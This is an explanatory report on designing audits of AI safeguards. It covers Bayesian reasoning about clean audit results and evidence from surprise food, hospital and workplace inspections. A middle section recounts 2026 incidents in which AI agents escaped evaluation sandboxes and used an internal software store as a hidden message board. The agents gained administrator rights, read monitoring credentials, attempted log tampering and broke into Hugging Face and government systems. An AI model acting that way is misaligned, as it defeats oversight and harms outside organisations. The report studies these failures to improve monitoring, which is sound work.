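# How to Design AI Audits and Evaluations That Find Real Safeguard Failures

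## What is a safeguard audit, and what does a clean result prove?

A safeguard audit is an independent check of whether the protections around an AI system do what its developer says they do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind surround their large general-purpose models with safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, sealed test environments (sandboxes) that keep a model away from outside computers, monitors for bad behaviour, and rules about which staff receive which alarms. The developers describe these safeguards in public reports, and customers, governments and investors have to decide how far to rely on the descriptions. An auditor gathers or verifies evidence before agreeing with the developer's description.

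Auditing is well established in finance, aviation and food safety, but it is new in AI, where people still use its terms loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to define them. Its glossary defines an "assessment" as any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. A company can therefore truthfully announce an outside assessment of a safeguard that no outsider tested. The glossary defines an audit more strictly, as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For frontier developers, whose systems are within about a year of the best available, the paper also requires that a third party do the audit, with deep and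 secure access to non-public information.

A safeguard audit involves both verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean anything that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. A narrower definition is more useful for safeguards, where an evaluation is a structured test of a model, system or safeguard that produces a measured result.

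### Three questions about one classifier

Suppose a developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on every request to its model and every reply. The classifier is meant to block exchanges that would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer announces that its systems "block dangerous biology requests".

An auditor can do little with that sentence because it doesn't specify a category of request, a product or a success rate, so hardly any observation could contradict it. A usable safety claim is specific enough that a test could show it to be false. For example, the developer might say that the classifier covers every product through which customers reach the model and blocks at least 95% of requests in a written list of categories, including requests from people who rephrase after a refusal. (The figure is invented.) A safeguard failure is then a case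 in which the classifier falls short of the claim under conditions that can occur in real use.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers, but the approach suits a biology filter just as well. It depends on developers to supply the claims, though, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies' statements about how well their safeguards work were often vague. They gave this as one reason why outsiders had mostly taken measurements and seldom confirmed claims.

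Once the claim is specific, the auditor can check whether the classifier exists on paper, whether it is running as described, and whether it stops what the developer built it to stop. A classifier can easily pass the first check and fail either of the others. A policy may require the classifier on all traffic while a configuration mistake leaves one older product without it. Or the classifier may run everywhere as specified but fail to recognise dangerous requests that its designers did not anticipate.

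Document review means checking that policies, records and reports exist and are complete, without testing whether the safeguards work. It shows whether the classifier is documented. It also gives some evidence of whether the classifier is running, since Brundage and colleagues list system logs, approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads among the records an auditor might see. A log of requests blocked last Tuesday is decent evidence that the classifier was on that day for the traffic that reached it. But the log doesn't record traffic that never reached the classifier, which is the traffic an auditor would worry about.

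The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes most of this in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says documentation records a safeguard's intended design and gives limited insight into how the safeguard performs under stress. It adds that a review of test methods cannot catch implementation errors or faults that appear only when the system runs. The concession carries some weight because the forum's members are the firms that auditors would examine.

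To find out whether the classifier stops dangerous requests, an independent tester has to send it requests that it ought to block and see what happens. Reading alone can't settle this, because even a reviewer who studies the developer's own test results is limited to what the developer chose to test. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes adversarial testers, who look for ways to break a safety measure, from other reviewers, who confirm that it is present.

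### What the paperwork is good for

Document review is still worthwhile, and its best use is to help auditors decide what to test. A design document for the biology classifier would list the categories it should block, the products it covers, the score at which it intervenes, the version in service and the people who receive its alerts. The auditor can check each entry against the running system. An auditor who skips the reading may spend scarce days attacking something the developer never claimed to protect, or may never learn that the older product exists.

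Reading can also expose bad reasoning that a tester who only sends requests might not notice. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that reviewers find in safety arguments, including circular reasoning, selective use of data, and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also gives a biological example, in which a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and provide little evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Our developer's 95% could have the same fault. If the figure comes from textbook questions, a careful reader can see, before anyone tests the classifier, that it does not support the claim.

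A written claim can be the starting point for checking. In November 2026, for example, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had a hard time reaching the second conclusion. The review covered the automation of AI research, so it is not evidence about classifiers.

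### The arithmetic of a clean report

Now suppose that the auditor finishes and reports no serious gap in the classifier. How much should that reassure anyone?

It depends mostly on the audit's detection rate, the probability that the audit finds a failure that is present. One minus the detection rate is the miss rate. A false alarm is the opposite error, a report of a failure that is not there. (The classifier has misses and false alarms of its own, when it lets a dangerous request through or blocks a student's homework. Those concern single requests. The audit's errors concern the safeguard as a whole.)

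Suppose that 30 out of 100 classifiers like this one have a serious gap. Assume for now that auditors never raise false alarms.

If the audit has a detection rate of 20%, auditors find 6 of the 30 gaps and miss 24. The 70 sound classifiers also get clean reports, so 24 of the 94 classifiers with clean reports have a gap. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a gap only slightly, from 30% to about 26%.

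If the detection rate is 90%, auditors find 27 gaps and miss 3. That leaves 73 clean reports, of which 3, or about 4%, come from audits that missed a gap.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write p for the chance of a gap before the audit and d for the detection rate. Then:

chance of a gap after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The chance of a gap after a clean report also depends on the starting chance, which people will disagree about. The table shows the result for three starting chances.

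| Chance of a gap before the audit | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

Someone who trusts the developer and starts with a 10% estimate of a serious gap will be fairly comfortable after a clean result from any of these audits, mainly because they already were. A sceptic who starts at 60% should still think a gap is more likely than not after a clean result from the weak audit. The developer can publish the same sentence, "independent auditors found no serious gaps", in every case in the table.

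False alarms only slightly change the chance that a clean report misses a gap. If auditors wrongly report a gap in 10% of sound classifiers, that chance rises from 26% to 28% for the weak audit and stays between 4% and 5% for the strong one. False alarms do make adverse reports less reliable. The weak audit now produces 6 true findings and 7 false ones, so its adverse reports are wrong more often than right, while about four in five of the strong audit's are correct. This is a decent reason to let developers respond to a finding before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, provided that developers correct facts and do not steer conclusions. If an audit is as likely to report a gap in a sound classifier as in a faulty one, its reports provide no information about whether a gap exists.

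The weakest part of this calculation is d, the chance of finding a failure that is present. The 20% and 90% figures for document review and testing are illustrative, not measured. Estimating a real detection rate, and working out how much a run of finding nothing should count for, is a separate statistical problem. Brundage and colleagues compare current practice with their ideal on nine dimensions, including access, rigour and independence, but detection rate is not one of them. They do observe that evaluations often struggle to identify failures, and that the worst thing an evaluator finds sets only a lower bound on the worst that the system could do.

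An audit's detection rate depends on the type of failure. The same team might be very good at finding a product that lacks the classifier and poor at finding the requests that only an expert biologist would think to make. Its clean report would then be strong evidence that the classifier covers every product but weak evidence that it stops experts, so readers need to know which failures the team looked for. Document review may catch a missing policy nearly every time, but it could miss nearly every classifier that runs as specified and still fails to recognise dangerous requests, unless the developer's own tests happen to reveal the weakness.

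A clean result can also go out of date. Developers constantly change models, filters and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Financial auditors have long faced a related problem, the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

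### Who checks AI developers today

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. Internal teams know the systems best and have the most computing power and time. But they work for an employer that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Their work is not an audit, however good it is, because they are not independent.

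Outside evaluators working under contract or agreement with a developer are a small group. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialised workforce, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred people. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Most of the private organisations are specialised non-profits. Apollo works on deception, SecureBio on biological risk, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internals. OpenAI has used outside evaluators to test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Developers also hire conventional security auditors, whose field is mature, but a certificate for ordinary information security does not show whether a biology classifier works.

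Governments also run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, the largest that Brundage and colleagues describe, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Independent researchers usually have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs as any customer can. This is less of a handicap for testing the biology classifier than it sounds, because a researcher with an ordinary account gets no special treatment from the developer, and such treatment can spoil a test of the controls on a public platform. Such testing may break the terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

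They wrote that auditing of frontier developers in the full sense "does not yet exist" as of the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as the public, and few looked at safeguards or at how a company was run. The nearest thing to an audit was work such as METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. They placed that work on the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports.

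Since then, several developers have given METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with the models' raw written reasoning and private information about how the developers monitored AI inside their companies. METR assessed the companies as well as the models. In mid-September Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer with access close to an employee's. They come from the consulting firm Accenture, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR's research inside Anthropic that autumn was a separate project, according to an Anthropic co-founder's statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

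OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company whose researchers will analyse models during training. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access was much narrower than the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose the four groups well but has not kept the promise, which seems a fair reading.

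Parts of what Brundage and colleagues asked for now exist, but they cover only some safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assignments. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations in a six-week on-site pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of these assignments tests a classifier against misuse. Specialised firms such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs do more of this work, but Brundage and colleagues note that it tends to probe a single system, with less attention to the controls that monitor for misuse across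 a platform's many accounts.

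## Why did internal monitoring miss the serious failures of 2026?

Much of the checking that AI developers do themselves is monitoring, in which software watches for odd behaviour and staff decide what to do about it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. OpenAI found out a week after the intrusion ended, although its staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before it began. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days.

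The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Allegations of weak monitoring had surfaced a month earlier, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. The report deserves some suspicion because OpenAI is describing its own failure, but much of it is unflattering, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, so we mostly have OpenAI's word for the warnings of May and June.

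The models were working as agents, able to run programs and use tools over many steps. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing such work. That left the sandbox as the main safeguard. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, an internal store that was connected to the internet.

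### The detection timeline

In May, agents in training runs began using Artifactory as an improvised message board, leaving notes there for one another. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what the team decided. The investigators later found that agents in an unrelated workload had written files to Hugging Face on 26 May, the earliest confirmed write to an outside platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

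On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a program probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason why. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but staff did not find the evidence until July.

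OpenAI reopened the matter only after the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI describes an alert from its monitoring systems on 5 July, although according to the timeline at the back of the same report, responders noticed the unusual activity while they were restoring the service. OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that the outage prompted the inquiry, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. This is at best a partial success for monitoring, since agents that caused less disruption might have gone on for longer.

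The responders now found that agents controlled Artifactory as administrators. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and told the vendor about the flaw. They had a rebuilt copy running early on 6 July. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, even though a team had seen it in May and the June responders had seen it again. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, Axios reported, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

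Agents regained internet access by another route less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went live. On 8 July they also set up a new message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's account mentions no internal alert between 8 and 18 July.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected its data.

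On 19 July, shortly after noon UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. The activity came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies realised only then that they were probably looking at the same event.

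No OpenAI monitor detected the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but that is true only of the attack on OpenAI's own network. Connecting the two incidents depended partly on evidence from Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might well have learned of the intrusion from the server name in Hugging Face's records.

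### How the other intrusions came to light

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June, and this time no alarm went off. The agent was looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, it got in anyway, read non-public files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, seems to have noticed.

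OpenAI found the case by going back through old records. It told Information Age that a review begun after the Hugging Face attack had identified the activity (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI's security team had logged the portal case by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened.

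OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the breach until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. It said it had spent the month's delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without raising the matter, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The email went unread for about 36 hours, until the agency's daily check of the mailbox, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

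An Australian taskforce investigated why nobody had noticed the intrusion there. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the resulting review, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting, but has not published the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

Much less is public about how Anthropic and Google found their cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says this disclosure and a similar one from Meta came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but doesn't describe how either company discovered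 its incidents. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, Mynavi News reported. Google may have known about the intrusions before it confirmed them.

The disclosure dates show that outsiders waited months to learn of the Anthropic and Google cases. Both companies may also have searched old records after the Hugging Face break-in drew attention to the subject, but the dates can't confirm that. Of these break-ins at outside organisations, only the one at Hugging Face is known to have been caught while it was happening, and Hugging Face itself caught it.

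### Where the monitoring broke down

Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. This seems right for 8 to 13 July, but less so for 27 June, when a monitoring tool did raise an alert, which staff investigated and then discounted.

Monitoring prevents harm only if a sensor covers the activity, someone reads the alert correctly, the news reaches a person who can stop the work, and the response removes the cause. To take an invented figure, if each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

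OpenAI's staff noticed something in May, June and early July, so only three of the four steps remained each time. By the same arithmetic, if each step worked 80% of the time, a company would fail on all three occasions about 12% of the time. OpenAI could have been unlucky, but more likely the steps worked less than 80% of the time, or the same weakness contributed to all three failures.

Internal monitoring sometimes missed failures because no monitor was running. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The agents' reasoning was often frank. One wrote that what it was doing to Hugging Face was "arguably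 unauthorized", but no monitor was reading it at the time.

The June alert shows how staff can see a real warning and treat it as routine. Hacking is expected during a hacking test, so activity that would alarm a bank's security team can look like the test going to plan. Tracing an alert to a known test explains where the activity came from, but it doesn't show that the activity is staying within the test's limits. Australian officials may have made a milder version of this mistake. The deputy prime minister first described the agent's contact with three other government-run sites as "entirely normal", but according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them before it turned to the Medicare portal.

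Lack of escalation is the weakness that OpenAI admits most plainly. One explanation it offers is that such behaviour isn't clearly either a safety or a security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A security responder who sees a compromised server will want to repair it. An alignment researcher would probably have been more interested in the message board, because agents that were supposed to work separately were using it to share what they had learned. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of the July response had information about the server but not about the message board.

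The repairs of 5 and 6 July therefore fixed only a symptom. They closed particular routes, but agents still had a shared store with a path to the internet, and they still had reasons to look for such a path. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board came from that set. Repairs to Artifactory also could not undo the main model's training, which had been under way while the earlier board existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on and had sometimes earned a reward.

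The missing sensor reflected a more general habit of protecting products more heavily than research, which makes sense if the danger comes from customers. But the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few staff used, so a check tied to a product launch would never have covered it. It ran with fewer protections than a public chatbot, on a task that rewarded it for breaking into things.

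Agents could also potentially interfere with the monitoring itself, a weakness that did no known damage but could have been worse than the others. While responders were working on the 19 July alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Agents had also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors.

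### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI replies that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It offers several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as high-risk. They no doubt would have, since ExploitGym consists of attacking software. But classifiers that flag a test because it involves hacking can't distinguish an agent that stays in the sandbox from one that has left it. OpenAI had switched them off because they would have blocked the entire evaluation, not just the escape.

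OpenAI also built a new evaluation after the incident. Models in it compromised out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. This is a large effect, though a preliminary one, and it concerns prevention more than detection. It might not be large enough for agents that pass on whatever works. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, by METR and Redwood's count, and 1% of 700 is still seven. (The comparison is crude. Many of the 700 joined something that others had started, and with fewer agents starting things there might have been nothing to join.)

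The evidence about auto-review is more persuasive. Auto-review uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, then blocks them or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But OpenAI already knew these transcripts were bad and gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary ones. An unattended evaluation also has no user to ask, so the reviewer would have to block actions on its own.

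OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the result probably overstates how well it would detect new incidents. It would be more informative to test the early July version on the same transcripts and the new version on incidents its designers have not seen, but OpenAI reports neither result.

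Staff would also have had to act on a page for an extra day's notice in July to help. Two weeks before the intrusion, they had an alert and a fairly good explanation of it, but they let the run continue.

### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it uses "should" instead of "could".

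It is fair to say that the first notes in May look worrying only in hindsight, since an agent asking for a missing file would have looked harmless to almost anyone at the time. That defence is weaker for 27 June, when the responders knew that the agents were communicating through Artifactory and using it to move through the network. That was enough to see that the sandbox was not isolating the agents as intended. By 5 July the company also knew that agents had taken over a server. It did not yet know that the agents would find another way out within days and attack another company.

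To allow for hindsight, we can ask whether a sensible rule, written beforehand, would have stopped the work. One such rule would be to halt any run that crosses its assigned boundary, and to restart it only when someone can explain how it did so and why it won't happen again. That rule would have applied in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but it would also have caused an unknown number of needless stops. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled in those months. The June decision looks much worse if there were only a few than if there were thousands.

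### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its research machines, setting tripwires, and building software that can halt a whole category of evaluations at once. New rules will specify which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it.

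The most important change is to how OpenAI handles alerts that staff can't quickly resolve. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI was still building the means to stop evaluations when staff don't respond, so CyberScoop's *OpenAI* overstates the change when it describes unresolved problems as pausing the work automatically.

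In June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, so putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue is a real improvement. But much of the new rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The June alert was accurate, and the responders had an innocent-sounding explanation for it. If "this is only the hacking test" is enough to dismiss an alert, the new rule would have led to the same decision.

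The number of false alerts will matter too. Suppose the monitors wrongly page someone once in every million runs, which would be an excellent rate. A billion runs, fewer than OpenAI reviewed when it found the Medicare case, would produce 1,000 false pages. If each took 30 minutes to check, staff would spend 500 hours on them, and each false page would make staff a little more likely to treat the next alert as routine.

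## Do unannounced inspections find more than announced ones?

OpenAI's safeguards failed on ordinary working days, when no outsider was looking. An auditor who visits on an agreed date sees a company that has had time to prepare. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters at an AI developer, but researchers have compared surprise and scheduled inspections of restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes. Surprise inspections seem to find more when staff can fix a problem quickly and have something to lose if an inspector sees it. When either condition is missing, the evidence that they find more is weak.

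### Why a company would comply

The usual starting point is an argument that the economist Gary Becker made about crime in 1968. A company that could save money by breaking a rule will follow the rule if the penalty it can expect is larger than the saving:

inspection probability × detection rate × penalty > saving from the violation

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being inspected each year, breaking a rule saves it 10, and the penalty if caught is 100. If inspectors find 80% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, which is more than the saving, so the company complies. Now suppose the company learns the date in advance and tidies up, which cuts the detection rate by 53%, to about 38%. The expected penalty falls to about 7.5, so breaking the rule becomes cheaper than complying, even though the inspection frequency and penalty haven't changed.

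Advance notice therefore leads inspectors to miss problems during the inspection and companies to take less care for the rest of the year. The second effect is easy to overlook because inspection records improve while compliance gets worse.

Higher penalties could make up for this. In the example, any penalty above about 133 would restore compliance. But a larger penalty also gives a company more reason to hide things. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2016) models a firm that can invest in avoiding detection. The best fine in the model was always the largest possible one when inspections were a surprise, but was sometimes smaller when they were announced.

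The model assumes that the company is making a choice, which fits some safeguard failures better than others. For example, the prospect of an inspection might have led OpenAI to protect its research as heavily as its products. But a configuration mistake that nobody knows about isn't a choice, so a penalty can only give staff a reason to look for it.

### Restaurants that knew an inspector was coming

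The 53% in the example comes from Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, and it had to book each call with the manager. Most other food businesses still received unannounced visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't, using inspections from 2018 to 2022. Violations in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch.

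A camera might miss things that an inspector in the room would see, so a fall in recorded violations could come from the video rather than the advance notice. To separate the two, Makofske tracked five violations that inspectors check by measurement both on site and by video, such as the temperature of stored food and the strength of sanitiser. Before the switch, on-site inspectors found an average of 0.27 of these per visit. Video inspections found 53% fewer than that. Nearly all of the drop appeared at a kitchen's first video inspection and vanished when surprise visits resumed, so the kitchens probably hadn't just learned better habits.

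The separation isn't perfect, because on a video call the manager holds the thermometer and can also get a good reading by picking the coldest shelf. Some of the 53% may therefore be an effect of video.

Makofske also found signs of the second kind of damage. Video inspections recorded 39% fewer violations overall than inspections before the switch. When inspectors first returned without warning, they found 25% more violations than before the switch, or about 15% more when minor violations are given less weight. The deterrence model predicts this increase if managers had relaxed because they expected another video call. By the second surprise visit, violations were back near their old level.

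The slackening was worst in kitchens with bad records. Severity-weighted violations rose by 46% among high-risk kitchens that had done very badly in a 2018 inspection, but hardly changed among kitchens with spotless records. Just before each inspection, managers in Maricopa could also decide whether to have a letter grade published. They chose publication 6.6% more often when the inspection was by video. An AI developer that can choose which of its audits to publish has a similar advantage.

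In Las Vegas, inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip, so staff at the later ones may hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results on different days. When inspectors visited a restaurant first, they gave it 21% more demerits and cited it for 31% more critical violations than when they visited it later in the trip. The difference came mostly from violations that staff could fix quickly.

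Los Angeles County's data gave the date of each inspection but not the order within a day, so *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared days when inspectors visited one business at a shared site with days when they visited several. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on the single-visit days, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. This probably understates the effect of surprise, because the first business inspected on each multiple-visit day was also taken by surprise.

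The Maricopa effect is much larger than it looks beside the other two, because if notice cuts the count by 53%, an unannounced inspection more than doubles it. The gap might arise because a booked appointment probably gives managers more time to prepare than a rumour that the inspector is next door, but the cities and rules also differ. All three studies are by the same economist, and replication by someone else would be reassuring.

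Makofske cites similar work on air pollution by another economist, Zou. Some American pollution monitors ran only every sixth day, and satellites measured 1.6% less pollution near them on the days they ran. The effect is small, but the satellites were independent of the inspection programme.

### What hospital and workplace inspections add

American hospitals receive unannounced visits from the Joint Commission, the body that accredits them. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during those visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. About 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death per 830 admissions.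 In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points.

The result is statistically fragile, since the confidence interval for the main figure almost includes zero, and other measures such as infections did not change significantly. If the result is right, staff work differently while inspectors are in the building, and the difference affects whether patients live. The study doesn't compare surprise visits with scheduled ones. Its lesson for auditors is that an unannounced visit is a surprise only until they arrive, after which people know they are being watched.

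Workplace studies show that inspections can do good, but not whether surprise improves them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the paper, injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The reviewers rated the evidence as only moderate. Inspectors had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list the inspectors had picked from, so they had to build their own comparison group.

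The same researchers then studied a lottery in which the federal safety agency chose workplaces to inspect from a list of dangerous ones. Among 13,251 workplaces, those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it includes the fifth of selected workplaces that the agency never inspected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

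None of these workplace studies compares unannounced inspections with announced ones. American law is still written on the assumption that surprise is valuable. Under the inspection rules of OSHA (1971), the federal workplace safety agency, anyone who gives a company unauthorised warning of an inspection can go to prison for up to six months. When the agency does allow notice, it normally gives no more than 24 hours.

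### Evidence that surprise adds little

The most direct test did not show that unannounced inspections find more. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. They gave every hospital a date for a closing meeting, so all of them expected inspectors two days before it. At 12 hospitals, the inspectors arrived about three months early. They found less than full compliance in 4.0% of their ratings there, compared with 3.5% at the hospitals inspected on the expected date, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

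However, the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and wouldn't affect accreditation. In the deterrence model, if the penalty is zero, the expected penalty is zero with or without notice. The trial may therefore show only that people don't prepare for an inspection that has no consequences.

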